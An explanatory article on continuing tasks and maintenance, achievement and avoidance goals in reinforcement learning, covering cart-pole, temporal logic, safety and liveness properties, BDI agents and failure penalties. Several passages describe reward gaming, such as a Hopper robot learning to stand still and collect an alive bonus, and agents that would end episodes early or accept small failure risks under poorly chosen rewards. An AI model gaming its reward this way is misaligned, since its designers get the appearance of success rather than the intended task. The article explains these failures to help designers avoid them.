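# Continuing tasks and terminating goals in reinforcement learning: conditions to maintain and failures to avoid

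## What are continuing tasks, and what does it mean to reach, maintain or avoid something?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, or *agent*, interacts with an *environment*, which is everything it cannot change at will. At each time step the agent observes the environment, picks an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. Over many steps it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and StarCraft, make simulated bodies run and hop, and move robot arms.

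Some of these tasks have a natural finish. A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and an agent in a maze is done once it gets out. Other tasks have no such end. An operator who puts an agent in charge of a chemical plant wants the temperature to stay within limits for as long as the plant runs. The agent can fail at this task, but it never reaches a point where it has succeeded and can stop. The usual classroom example is keeping a pole balanced on a cart.

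### Pole balancing and the basic vocabulary

In the cart-pole problem, a loose hinge joins a pole to the top of a cart that rolls along a straight track. The agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from toppling. Barto, Sutton and Anderson described the problem in 1983, and most researchers now use the version in Gymnasium, an open-source library of practice environments. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page gives the rules for this version.

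The *state* consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A proper state includes everything about the past that helps predict the future. The angle alone is not enough, because a pole three degrees off vertical may be falling or rising. The agent has two actions, pushing left or right with the same fixed force, so it cannot wait. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. "Push towards the side the pole leans to" is a crude policy.

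The reward is +1 for every step. A single reward therefore carries little information, and what the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the total of the rewards still to come. In its general form the return from time $t$ is

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum. With $\gamma$ below 1 it is a *discounted return*, in which each reward weighs less the later it comes. Discounting keeps the total finite: a pole that stays up forever earns an infinite plain sum, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it earns $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Discounting also favours speed. In an example that Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through with the same factor, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent gets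 it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Murphy also reads the factor as an assumption about lifespan, a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the interaction stops at the next step. At 0.99, that means planning for a life of about a hundred steps.

An *episode* is one attempt at the task. In Gymnasium it begins with all four numbers close to zero, so the pole is nearly upright and still. It ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees either way, or when the centre of the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. Either event puts the agent in a *terminal state*, after which no reward counts in that episode. A *reset* then returns the cart and pole to a starting state that doesn't depend on the previous episode, and the next attempt begins.

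An episode also stops at a *time limit* of 500 steps, even if the pole is still standing perfectly. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, call the fall "termination" and the time limit "truncation", and complain that the library's predecessor did not clearly distinguish them. The difference matters because many algorithms estimate the *value* of a state, the return the agent can expect from there on. That value is zero after a fall, but after a time limit the agent could have continued to collect reward, so the algorithm should fill in an estimate of the return that would have followed. Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a racing car that must complete a set number of laps. If finishing the last lap counts as termination, the agent isn't penalized for crossing the line in a state that would have led to a crash a moment later. If it counts as truncation, the agent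 learns to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower over those laps.

### One pole, set up in two ways

A task is *episodic* if the interaction splits into separate attempts, each ending in a terminal state and followed by a reset. It is *continuing* if the agent interacts with its environment continuously, with no built-in end. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as examples of continuing tasks. In portfolio management, for instance, nobody can reset the market to its starting state. The paper also includes tasks in which a reset is possible but what happens afterward still matters, such as a cleaning robot that gets tangled in cables and may ask a person to carry it back to its dock.

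The same physical system can be posed as either an episodic or a continuing task. In the episodic version of pole balancing, the agent gets +1 per step until the pole falls, so the undiscounted return is the number of steps the pole stayed up. In the continuing version, the agent receives −1 when the pole tips past its limit, the pole is reset upright on the next step, and the task continues. All other rewards are zero. A fall that comes $K$ steps from now contributes $-\gamma^{K-1}$ to the discounted return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about −0.91 for a fall ten steps away and about −0.007 for one 500 steps away. In both versions, the agent does best by keeping the pole up as long as it can.

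A more thorough conversion also removes the reset. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, took the standard cart pole and deleted its termination conditions. The cart may roll anywhere and the pole may hang at any angle. The agent still earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole is within 12 degrees of vertical, and nothing otherwise. If the pole falls, the agent has to swing it back up. This makes the problem harder, but it isn't the only difficulty. In most trials, the baseline algorithm, which maximised average reward (the long-run reward per step), failed to learn even to keep the cart within 2.4 units of the centre.

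Two things usually happen at the end of an episode. The algorithm receives a signal that no more reward will count, and something moves the cart and pole back to the start. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, stress that these events are independent, though they tend to coincide. They class both as "task accessories", aids to learning that are not part of the core problem. A simulator can reset a robot several times within one episode. Resetting a real robot takes time, during which its agent can do nothing useful.

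*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the termination signal from the physical reset. A2C, a common algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together, was trained on Catch, a game in which a paddle must meet a ball. With ordinary episodes, A2C scored 0.996 on a normalised scale of reward per step. Hiding the termination signal but keeping the physical resets cut the score to 0.0007, and adding an artificial signal every 29 steps raised it to 0.992. In this set-up, the signal alone determined whether A2C mastered the game or learned almost nothing. This is a single configuration, so the result may not generalise. In a version of the game that never ends, A2C scored 0.006, but DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action, reached 0.769.

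Physical resets also matter. Wan and colleagues ran four well-known algorithms on five simulated robots without resets, and on three of the robots no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most of its runs. When they added random resets, with a probability of at most 1 in 100 per step, results improved greatly in several cases. The resets returned agents to familiar states, masking two problems. One was that agents got stuck, as when a humanoid that was supposed to stand up spent long stretches in one poor posture, although it could in principle have reached any other. The other was that a swimming robot's recorded joint angle drifted to ever larger negative values, so its agent kept receiving inputs it had not seen before. When the researchers wrapped the angle into a single turn, which left the physics unchanged, three of the four algorithms did far better.

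### Reaching, maintaining and avoiding

A reward of +1 per step, a penalty of −1 per fall and a score for time spent upright all express roughly the same goal, so it helps to state that goal directly. An agent's *specification* is the full statement of what it must reach, maintain and avoid. It consists of three kinds of goal. An *achievement goal* is a condition that must become true once, after which the agent can drop it. A *maintenance goal* is a condition that must stay true, or that the agent must restore when it is lost, for as long as the agent runs. An *anti-goal* is a state or event the agent must avoid.

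*Linear temporal logic*, a notation that computer scientists first used for checking whether systems behave correctly, expresses all three compactly. Its formulas describe whole runs, meaning infinite sequences of states, and each run either satisfies a formula or violates it. Two operators do most of the work:

- **G** stands for "always". The formula G up is true of a run if the pole is up at every step.
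- **F** stands for "eventually". The formula F goal is true of a run if the agent is at the goal on at least one step, however late.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses these operators to express three classic control problems, all included in Gymnasium.

| Formula | In words | Task | What terminates an episode | Time limit |
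|---|---|---|---|---|
| G up | always upright | pole balancing | the pole tilts too far or the cart goes too far | 500 steps |
| F goal | eventually at the goal | a car climbing a hill | the car reaches the goal | 200 steps |
| F G up | eventually upright for good | swinging up a pendulum | nothing | 200 steps |

In *Mountain Car*, a car starts at rest near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page, the engine is weaker than gravity on the steep part of the slope, so the car must first back up the opposite side to gather speed. The reward is −1 per step, so the quickest route to the flag has the highest return. The task ends when the car reaches the flag. An F goal is met at that point, regardless of whether the car would have stayed on the hilltop or rolled down the other side.

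The pendulum hangs from a fixed point and starts at a random angle. The agent applies a limited twisting force to swing it upright and then hold it there. On the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* page, the reward is zero when the pendulum is upright and still and the agent applies no force. Otherwise it is negative, down to about −16.3 per step. F G up combines an achievement goal with a maintenance goal. It requires the pendulum to be up at every step from some point on. The reverse order, G F up, requires only that at every step the pendulum will be up again at some later step. A pendulum that whirls round forever satisfies this without ever staying upright.

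Avoidance doesn't need its own operator. Avoiding a fall means keeping "not fallen" true, so an anti-goal is G with a negation inside it. If "fallen" just means "not up", then G up and "never fallen" are the same goal. Maintenance and avoidance goals differ when a task has hazards that the maintenance goal doesn't cover. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) gave their cart-pole agent the goal G up together with G not-*a*, where *a* marks unsafe zones. The trained agent got the full score of 200, the number of steps in a test, though no finite test can show that an agent would always meet such a goal.

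A pole that falls after ten steps and one that falls after ten million earn very different returns, but both violate G up, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change that. F G up allows any number of early falls, provided the pole eventually stays up for good. So when Jiang and colleagues removed the endings and let their agent swing the pole back up, they arguably changed the goal as well as the format, from something like G up to something closer to F G up.

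Getting an agent to keep a condition true, rather than just reach it, raises three questions. The first is whether to write the goal as a reward, a formula, a separate limit on behaviour, or a set of skills with their own stopping rules (known as options). The second is how an agent can learn from finite experience to satisfy a goal about all future time. The third is how an agent can learn what to maintain and what to avoid when nobody has written the goal down in full, without doing harm while it learns.

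## Why can some tasks not be written as a state to be reached?

A maze is solved when the agent reaches the exit, but no state of the cart and pole completes the balancing task. An upright, motionless pole has the same four numbers at step 500 as at step 3, so nothing in the state marks the task as finished. A designer could add a fifth number that counts upright steps and tell the agent to reach 500, but that would be a different task, since an agent that drops the pole at step 501 completes it. Any higher count would have the same problem, because the original task is to keep the pole upright indefinitely.

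### What a finite record can settle

Suppose someone watches a run and notes at each step whether the pole is up. The run goes on forever, but the record is finite at every step. The field of runtime verification studies what an observer can conclude from such a record. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) gives the observer three verdicts on a formula. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the formula, "false" if no continuation does, and "?" otherwise. Once the verdict is true or false, later observations never change it.

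The formulas for the three control tasks behave very differently under this test:

- **F up** (eventually up) becomes true at the first upright step. It never becomes false, because a pole that has been down for a million steps might still come up.
- **G up** (always up) becomes false at the first fall. It never becomes true, because the next step might bring a fall.
- **F G up** (eventually up for good) never gets a verdict. Take any record at all. If the pole stays up from then on, the run satisfies the formula, and if it stays down, the run violates it. Both futures remain possible however long the observer waits.

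Reaching a state means satisfying a formula of the first kind. A task can be written this way only if every successful run contains a moment when success becomes certain, whatever happens afterwards. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call a condition on runs with this feature a *guarantee property*. G up is not a guarantee property, because no successful run contains such a moment.

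The Gymnasium tasks end in the same pattern. Mountain Car ends at the step that confirms F goal (the car eventually reaches the goal), and pole balancing ends at the step that refutes G up (the pole always stays up). No step could confirm or refute F G up (the pendulum eventually stays up for good), and the pendulum task has only a time limit.

Amjad and colleagues also use a measure of distance that makes the asymmetry exact. Two runs that agree on their first $\ell$ states and then differ are $2^{-\ell}$ apart. Some runs match the perfect run, in which the pole never falls, until a fall at step 10, step 100 or step 1,000. The distance shrinks towards zero as the fall comes later, so there are failing runs arbitrarily close to the perfect run, and an observer who stops at any finite point cannot rule them all out. By contrast, if a run contains a fall, every run close enough to it contains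 the same fall.

All this assumes an observer who knows nothing about how the system works. Bollig also considers better-informed observers. In one example, a system emits the signal *p* any number of times, then either one *r* or one *e* (an error), and then *p* forever. An observer who knows this can declare "no error will ever occur" true on seeing the *r*. For the pole, comparable knowledge would be a proof that the policy never leaves some set of upright states. An agent that learns by trial and error starts without such knowledge, so it is unclear how far it can learn goals about all future time.

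### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, introduced a similar distinction for computer programs in 1977. A *safety property* states that some bad thing never happens, for instance that two processes never enter a protected section of code at the same time. A *liveness property* states that some good thing eventually happens, for instance that a program finishes. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the formal definition of liveness that became standard, next to one for safety. Write $P$ for the set of runs that satisfy a property:

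- $P$ is a safety property if every run outside $P$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into $P$.
- $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in $P$.

The bad thing in a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable step and cannot be undone. A liveness property can still be satisfied whatever has happened so far, and the good thing need not happen at any particular step. Alpern and Schneider give the example of a process that makes progress infinitely often.

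G up is a safety property, while F up and F G up are both liveness properties. This classification explains why no record can refute F up or F G up, but it doesn't show that F up is the only one of the three that a record can confirm. A designer who wants to know when to stop an agent will find it more useful to ask separately whether a record can confirm a property and whether a record can refute it. In the table below, U means "until", so *p* U *r* requires *r* to happen at some point and *p* to hold at every step before it.

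| Formula | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| F *p* | yes | no | liveness |
| G *p* | no | yes | safety |
| F G *p* | no | no | liveness |
| G F *p* | no | no | liveness |
| *p* U *r* | yes | yes | neither |
| *p* for the first 500 steps | yes | yes | safety |

The "until" formula is neither a safety property nor a liveness property because it combines the two. In "stay charged until home", the safety part forbids running low before getting home, and the liveness part requires getting home at some point. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property $P$ splits in this way. Their safety part is the smallest safety property that contains $P$, which consists of all runs that cannot be ruled out of $P$ from any finite record. In the example, this adds the runs that stay charged forever and never get home. Their liveness part is every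 run except the added ones, so the runs in both parts are exactly those in $P$. Amjad and colleagues proved the same theorem in a different way and checked their proof with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step.

Safety and liveness properties call for different kinds of proof. According to Alpern and Schneider, a safety proof rests on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof needs a well-foundedness argument, which typically finds a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. A program can sometimes satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. Lamport points out in *Liveness* that two processes are never in the protected section at the same time if no process ever enters it. Doing nothing doesn't work for the pole, which falls over if nobody pushes it.

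Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The pendulum comes up eventually" is a liveness property, but "the pendulum comes up within 100 steps" is a safety property, and a record of 100 steps is enough to tell whether it holds. An engineer who puts a deadline on every goal can test them all, but each deadline becomes part of its goal, as the count of 500 did for the pole.

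### Achieve, cease, maintain, avoid

Requirements engineers work out what a system must do before anyone builds it. KAOS, one of their methods, sorts goals into four patterns. *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model* (Matulevičius and Heymans, 2005) defines each pattern in one line and uses a model of the London Ambulance Service as its worked example. The formulas are the natural translations of these definitions into temporal logic, with ¬ for "not".

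| Pattern | What it requires of a property *p* | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | *p* eventually holds | F *p* |
| Cease | *p* eventually stops holding | F ¬*p* |
| Maintain | *p* always holds | G *p* |
| Avoid | *p* never holds | G ¬*p* |

Achieve and cease goals differ only by a negation, and so do maintain and avoid goals. The more fundamental difference is between F ("eventually") and G ("always"). KAOS also makes this distinction, saying that achieve and cease goals generate behaviour, while maintain and avoid goals restrict it. "Restrict" fits a rule such as "never send one ambulance to two places", but it fits pole balancing less well, because the agent has to keep pushing to hold the pole up. KAOS also has no single pattern for F G *p*, the pendulum's goal.

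### Maintenance as a cycle of repairs

A formula specifies which runs are acceptable, but not what an agent should do at a given moment. Researchers working on *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents had to specify that too. A BDI agent is a program that stores its beliefs, goals and chosen plans separately and reasons about them as it runs.

Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, define a goal as a set of "preferred progressions" (roughly, runs) that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. Even an achievement goal is therefore a set of runs, though one that can be described simply in terms of one state. In their taxonomy, maintenance goals refer to many states. They write achievement as F *p*, maintenance as G *p*, and maintenance over a limited period as *p* U *r*.

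They also describe a *reactive* maintenance goal, where the agent waits for things to go wrong and then fixes them. Their formula is G(¬*p* → F *p*), which means that whenever *p* is false, it will eventually be true again. This is equivalent to G F *p*, so even a pendulum that whirls round forever satisfies it, and no finite record can confirm or refute it. If a designer adds that the agent must restore *p* within 50 steps, the goal becomes a safety property, and 51 steps in a row without *p* refute it.

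In 2010 Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, turned maintenance into a procedure. They write a maintenance goal as maintain(C, π, R, P, S, F), where the last letter has nothing to do with the F of temporal logic:

- **C** is the condition to keep true.
- **π** is a prediction mechanism, such as looking ahead through the agent's plans.
- **R** is a recovery goal, which the agent adopts when it believes C is false.
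- **P** is a preventive goal, which the agent adopts when π predicts that C will become false.
- **S** is a success condition. When S becomes true, the goal ends.
- **F** is a failure condition. When F becomes true, the goal ends in failure.

After adopting the goal, the agent monitors C. As long as C holds and π does not predict that it will fail, the agent keeps the goal but takes no action for it, whereas it would drop an achievement goal at this point. In the reactive version, the agent adopts R when it finds that C is false. The proactive version also lets it adopt P as soon as π predicts that C will fail. Thangarajah and colleagues require R and P to be achievement goals so that each repair can finish. The agent then returns to monitoring, and the cycle continues until S or F becomes true.

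For the pole, C would be "within 12 degrees of vertical". The prediction π would use the angle and angular velocity, and P would be a push in time to stop the fall. R would be a swing back up to vertical. R is never needed in the standard version, because a fall ends the episode, but it is essential in the version by Jiang and colleagues, who removed the endings.

Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith (2015), in *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*, describe a Mars rover that must investigate a rock and then survey a canyon. Its maintenance goal is to keep the battery at 30% or more. The recovery goal, *PauseAndRecharge*, makes the rover stop until its solar cells have charged the battery. The preventive goal, *ConserveEnergy*, makes it move more slowly or put off some of the science. The success condition is that the rover has explored both the rock and the canyon.

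While the rover explores the rock, its charge drops below 30%. It adopts *PauseAndRecharge*, waits until it has recharged, and resumes. When it finishes with the rock, half the success condition is true, so it rates the maintenance goal as 50% complete. Because it has already recharged once, it predicts that it will soon have to again, and it may decide to travel more slowly. In the canyon it then finds four targets worth visiting, and the success condition expands to include them. Although nothing has gone wrong, the estimate falls from 50% to 20% because only one of the five targets is done.

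That estimate measures how close the rover is to no longer needing the goal. It doesn't measure how much of "always above 30%" the rover has achieved, because no such quantity exists. Thangarajah and colleagues keep a separate estimate for the progress of a repair, because a repair has an end.

Under the strict meaning of "maintain" used in KAOS, the rover failed permanently when its charge first dropped below 30%. The rover carried on because "maintain" has a weaker meaning in BDI programming, which is to restore the condition when it is lost. This weaker meaning makes sense only if the designer sets the threshold well above the level from which the rover can't recover. A rover at 29% can still recharge, but one with a flat battery may not recover. So a tolerant maintenance goal usually implies a strict anti-goal, in this case a flat battery, and the threshold provides a safety margin.

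### Is avoiding *p* the same as maintaining not-*p*?

In temporal logic, avoiding *p* and maintaining ¬*p* are the same goal, since both are written G ¬*p*. Xu (2026) argues in *Anti-Goal Reasoning* that they differ once a system has to reason from its goals back to its actions.

Xu uses Non-Axiomatic Logic, a logic for systems that never have enough knowledge or computing time. Each statement has two numbers that summarise its evidence. The *frequency* is the share of the evidence that supports the statement, and the *confidence* grows with the amount of evidence. A system can also use the logic to reason backwards from goals. If A usually leads to C, and C is a goal, then A should become a goal too.

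Designers of such systems have usually written "avoid hurt" as the goal "not-hurt". Xu shows what can go wrong with a light, a button and three statements, all with a confidence of 0.99:

- When the light is on, pressing the button leads to hurt, with frequency 0.7.
- Pressing the button in general leads to not-hurt, with frequency 0.9.
- The system has the goal not-hurt.

It is sensible to leave the button alone when the light is on and ignore it otherwise. Under the backward rule, however, pressing looks like a means to the goal because it usually leads to not-hurt, so the system presses even with the light off. When the light is on, the system also has a reason not to press, but that reason is based on a frequency of 0.7, against 0.9 for the reason to press. The system may therefore press the button to avoid hurt when pressing tends to cause it.

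Xu traces the problem to an ambiguity in "not-hurt" as a goal. It can mean that the absence of hurt is an event to produce, so anything that tends to precede that absence gains support. It can also mean that hurt is an event to avoid, so anything that tends to cause hurt loses support. Xu represents the second meaning as an "anti-goal". A goal's strength is the degree to which an event implies the system's desired state, and an anti-goal's strength is the degree to which an event implies the opposite of that state. Under a new rule, if A leads to C and C is an anti-goal, A becomes an anti-goal too.

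Some dangers do require action, so Xu adds an operation called *prevent*, which turns the anti-goal "hurt" into the goal "prevent hurt". The system may conclude that an action prevents hurt only if hurt follows without the action but not with it. In Xu's example, the machine overheats in hot conditions with the fan off but not with it on, so turning on the fan counts as prevention.

Xu tested the rules on four small cases with the same light and button. In each 160-cycle run, the system pressed the button or held back at random for the first 80 cycles, then acted on what it had inferred.

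| Case | What happens when the light is on | Given | Inferred | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act to obtain | pressing brings food | food is a goal | pressing is a goal | presses |
| Hold back to avoid | pressing brings hurt | hurt is an anti-goal | pressing is an anti-goal | does nothing |
| Act to avoid | hurt comes unless the system presses | hurt is an anti-goal | pressing is a goal | presses |
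| Hold back to obtain | food comes unless the system presses | food is a goal | pressing is an anti-goal | does nothing |

The system behaved as intended in all four cases. It kept collecting food after the random phase in the two food cases, and it almost stopped getting hurt in the two hurt cases. The cases where pressing changes what would otherwise have happened were harder to learn, because the system first had to detect that an expected event had not occurred. Xu compares this with an experiment in which people found it easier to learn to act for a reward or hold back to avoid a punishment than to hold back for a reward or act to avoid a punishment.

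These cases confirm that the rules work as Xu designed them to. But in each one the system learns a relation with a frequency of 1.0, so none of them recreates the conflict between 0.7 and 0.9 that motivated the theory.

The paradox also seems to combine two mistakes, and the ambiguity of "not-hurt" most directly explains only one. The system presses with the light off because it never evaluates what would happen if it didn't press. Xu's contrast requirement addresses that. It presses with the light on because it uses the overall figure of 90% not-hurt instead of the figure for presses under the light. If 70% of those presses end in hurt, only 30% end in not-hurt. Both figures can be true only if the light was on for at most one press in seven. A system that preferred the more specific evidence would not press the button under the light, even with the old notation.

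Xu's argument therefore does not affect the logical identity, since G ¬hurt describes the same runs under either name. But Xu shows that a system that searches for ways to achieve its goals can go wrong if it treats the absence of an event as another event to produce.

### Does the paradox arise in reinforcement learning?

A reinforcement learning agent compares the expected returns it estimates for each available action, rather than collecting reasons for an action. Xu's example gives nearly enough numbers to check what such an agent would do. Suppose the agent chooses between pressing and waiting, and receives a reward of −1 for hurt and 0 for everything else. Suppose also, since the example doesn't specify either, that waiting never leads to hurt and that the light was on for one press in ten.

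With the light on, pressing has an expected reward of −0.7 and waiting has 0, so the agent waits. With the light off, pressing has an expected reward of about −0.03, so the agent also waits. Even an agent that cannot see the light would compare −0.1 for pressing with 0 for waiting, and wait. If waiting with the light on always led to hurt, pressing would have an expected reward of −0.7 and waiting −1, so the agent would correctly press. Comparing actions already provides the contrast that Xu had to add as a separate rule.

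The wording of the goal doesn't matter here either. Suppose the designer words it as "pursue not-hurt" and gives a reward of +1 for every step without hurt. The average reward is now 0.3 for pressing under the light and 1 for waiting. Every figure is 1 higher than before, so the order is the same. This holds as long as the agent's choices don't affect how many steps it gets. When a failure ends the episode, they do, and the two rewards can favour different behaviour.

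Xu's other objection to reinforcement learning is that an agent that compares returns always picks an action. If every action has a negative expected return, it takes the least bad one, so a negative value does not mark an event as something to avoid. Xu's system acts only when an action has enough support and otherwise does nothing. That default suits the button, where inaction is harmless. In pole balancing, the agent has no option to wait, and the pole would fall if it did. Whether inaction is a safe default depends on the environment, and a reinforcement learning agent has to learn whether it is.

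### Four reward functions on a simulated robot

A related confusion can still arise in reinforcement learning from the reward. In 2018 a group of roboticists tried to write a standard reward function, usable for any task, for each of four goal types from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) literature: maintenance, approach, avoidance and achievement. Their robot was a simulated e-puck, a small two-wheeled machine with proximity sensors, in a walled arena five metres square. It learned with Dyna-Q, an algorithm that keeps its value estimates in a table and updates them with both real experience and experience simulated by a learned model of the environment.

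Let $S_t$ be the robot's state at step $t$, $g$ the goal state, $d$ the distance between two states, and $\rho$ a threshold. The robot received a reward of +1 when the condition in the table was true and −1 otherwise.

| Goal type | Condition for +1 |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | $S_t$ is within $\rho$ of $g$ |
| Approach | $S_t$ is closer to $g$ than $S_{t-1}$ was, but not yet within $\rho$ |
| Avoidance | $S_t$ is farther from $g$ than $S_{t-1}$ was, and $S_{t-1}$ was not within $\rho$ |
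| Achievement | the change from $S_{t-1}$ to $S_t$ is within $\rho$ of a target change |

The researchers ran ten trials of 25,000 steps for each goal. With the maintenance reward, the robot learned to drive forward at high speed, turn round when it met a wall and pick up speed again. It satisfied the goal on only about 493 steps per trial, and its longest unbroken stretch was 154 steps. It barely learned "stop for an obstacle in front", because in such a large arena it was rarely next to the right wall facing the right way.

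The achievement reward worked well for "increase the speed of both wheels", which the robot did on about 6,500 steps per trial. Once both wheels were at full speed, it could earn nothing more until it had slowed down. An achievement goal in the usual sense ends with the first success. Here the trial went on and the reward stayed in place, so the robot learned to achieve the same thing repeatedly, which is closer to G F than to F. Other achievement goals failed because the table of states was too coarse to register small changes in wheel speed.

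Approach and avoidance goals looked easy, because the robot earned +1 on roughly a third of all steps for every goal of either type. It did so even for an approach goal that the researchers judged impossible, a combination of sensor readings that no position in the arena seems to produce. The robot gets both rewards for moving in the right direction, whatever the distance, so a high score is weak evidence that it reached the state it was approaching or stayed away from the one it was avoiding.

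The avoidance reward also comes close to Xu's ambiguity. It rewards moving away, whereas an anti-goal requires only that the robot stay clear. A robot that stays motionless far from the hazard receives −1, and one that drifts back and retreats again receives +1 for each step of the retreat. The researchers did not report that their robot exploited this, and it seldom entered the states it was supposed to avoid, doing so at most 45 times on average for any goal and never for three of the twelve. They wrote down a "stay away" condition as an alternative, but tested the one that rewards moving away.

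They then combined the rewards using hand-written rules that determined which reward applied in the robot's current situation. One combination taught the robot to steer around obstacles without using the avoidance reward. It rewarded the robot for achieving a turn when something was near and for maintaining forward motion when nothing was. The robot received +1 on about 13,600 of 25,000 steps.

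## What does ending the episode on failure do to the objective?

When an episode ends, every later reward counts as zero. Whether this lowers the agent's return depends on the rewards it would have received by continuing. In pole balancing with a reward of +1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the pole up forever gives a discounted return of 100, so an agent that lets it fall loses that return.

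If a designer changes the reward to −1 per step and leaves everything else alone, keeping the pole up forever gives a return of −100, while dropping it after ten steps gives about −9.6. The best policy is then to knock the pole over as fast as possible, unless the fall carries a penalty of more than 100. Mountain Car also gives −1 per step, which works well because the episode ends at the flag and the agent should get there quickly. The same reward becomes dangerous when a task can also end in failure. If driving off a cliff near the car's starting point also ended the episode, an agent that had not yet found the flag might well learn to do that.

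### Adding a constant to every reward

The two pole rewards differ only by a constant, since −1 is +1 minus 2. In a continuing task, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of every policy, so their order stays the same. If the episode ends after $T$ steps, the shift adds

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

which depends on how long the agent lasts. A positive constant pays the agent to last longer, and a negative one pays it to finish sooner. Wan and colleagues therefore shifted rewards only in continuing tasks. The best policy was the same as before, but their algorithms usually learned much worse ones when every reward rose by 100.

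Designers of simulated robots often deliberately add a constant reward, called an "alive bonus", for each step without a fall. This bonus can keep a robot from learning its task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) used PPO, a popular policy-learning algorithm, to train a one-legged robot called Hopper to hop forward. Without discounting, the robot learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

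Benchmarks also differ in the reward they give on the failing step. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a simulated cheetah that gets a −1 penalty on that step, a four-legged robot that gets 0, and an ant that still gets its bonus of 1, minus control costs. These amounts are small, so most of the deterrent has to come from the later rewards the agent loses.

### How large must a failure penalty be?

A shortcut saves an agent ten steps, each with a reward of −1, but carries a 1% chance of failure. Without discounting, the agent gains 10 for certain and has a 1% chance of losing the difference in return between carrying on and failing. The shortcut raises the expected return whenever that difference is less than 1,000.

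The penalty is only part of the difference in value between carrying on and failing. To deter an agent from accepting a 1% chance of failure for a gain of 10, that difference has to exceed 1,000. The penalty therefore has to exceed 1,100 if carrying on is worth −100, but only 900 if carrying on is worth +100. If the chance of failure is one in a million, the difference has to exceed 10 million to deter the agent from the same gain. So for any finite penalty, some chance of failure is small enough that the agent does better by accepting it.

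When the outcome of every action is certain, however, a finite penalty is enough to rule out failure altogether, as Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions*. Their result concerns the *safe set*, which they call the viability kernel: the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. This set is smaller than the set of states that have not failed yet. For example, a pole tilted 11 degrees and falling fast is still within the 12-degree limit, but it is outside the safe set because no push can save it.

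The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The current state and action fully determine the next state.
- Rewards are bounded.
- An agent that has left the safe set fails within at most $T_f$ steps, whatever it does.

There is then a threshold $p^*$ such that, for any larger penalty, every optimal policy that starts in the safe set stays there. That policy also earns as much as the best policy that had to obey the safety rule from the outset. For discrete time steps, the threshold is

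$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{unsafe}}-R_{\text{safe}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

Here $R_{\text{doomed}}$ is the highest reward in any state outside the safe set. $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the highest reward for a step that doesn't lead into the safe set, and $R_{\text{safe}}$ is the lowest for a step that keeps the agent inside it. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any safe state for an agent that has to stay safe. The bracket is an upper limit on what the agent could gain by leaving the safe set. Dividing by $\gamma^{T_f}$ offsets the discounting of a penalty that arrives $T_f$ steps later.

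With −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives a penalty of 99 for any $T_f$. The failing step also gets the usual −1, which brings the total to the 100 in the pole example. With +1 per step, the formula gives −99, so the pole example needs no penalty.

The delay matters more when a doomed agent can still collect reward. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf gets −1 per unit of time while it drives, +1 while it falls off the edge, and 0 once it reaches the far end. With the settings the paper uses for its plots, the penalty must be above about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit and, by the same formula, about 295 if it lasts five. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one.

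In another experiment, a simulated satellite had to reach a target orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward was +1 at the target, any failure penalty above zero was enough. Rewarding the satellite for being near the right altitude at any speed raised the required penalty to 111, because the satellite then received reward in some states from which it could no longer avoid failing. A reward that discouraged high speed and thruster use raised the required penalty to 136, because it made some safe states look worse than unsafe ones.

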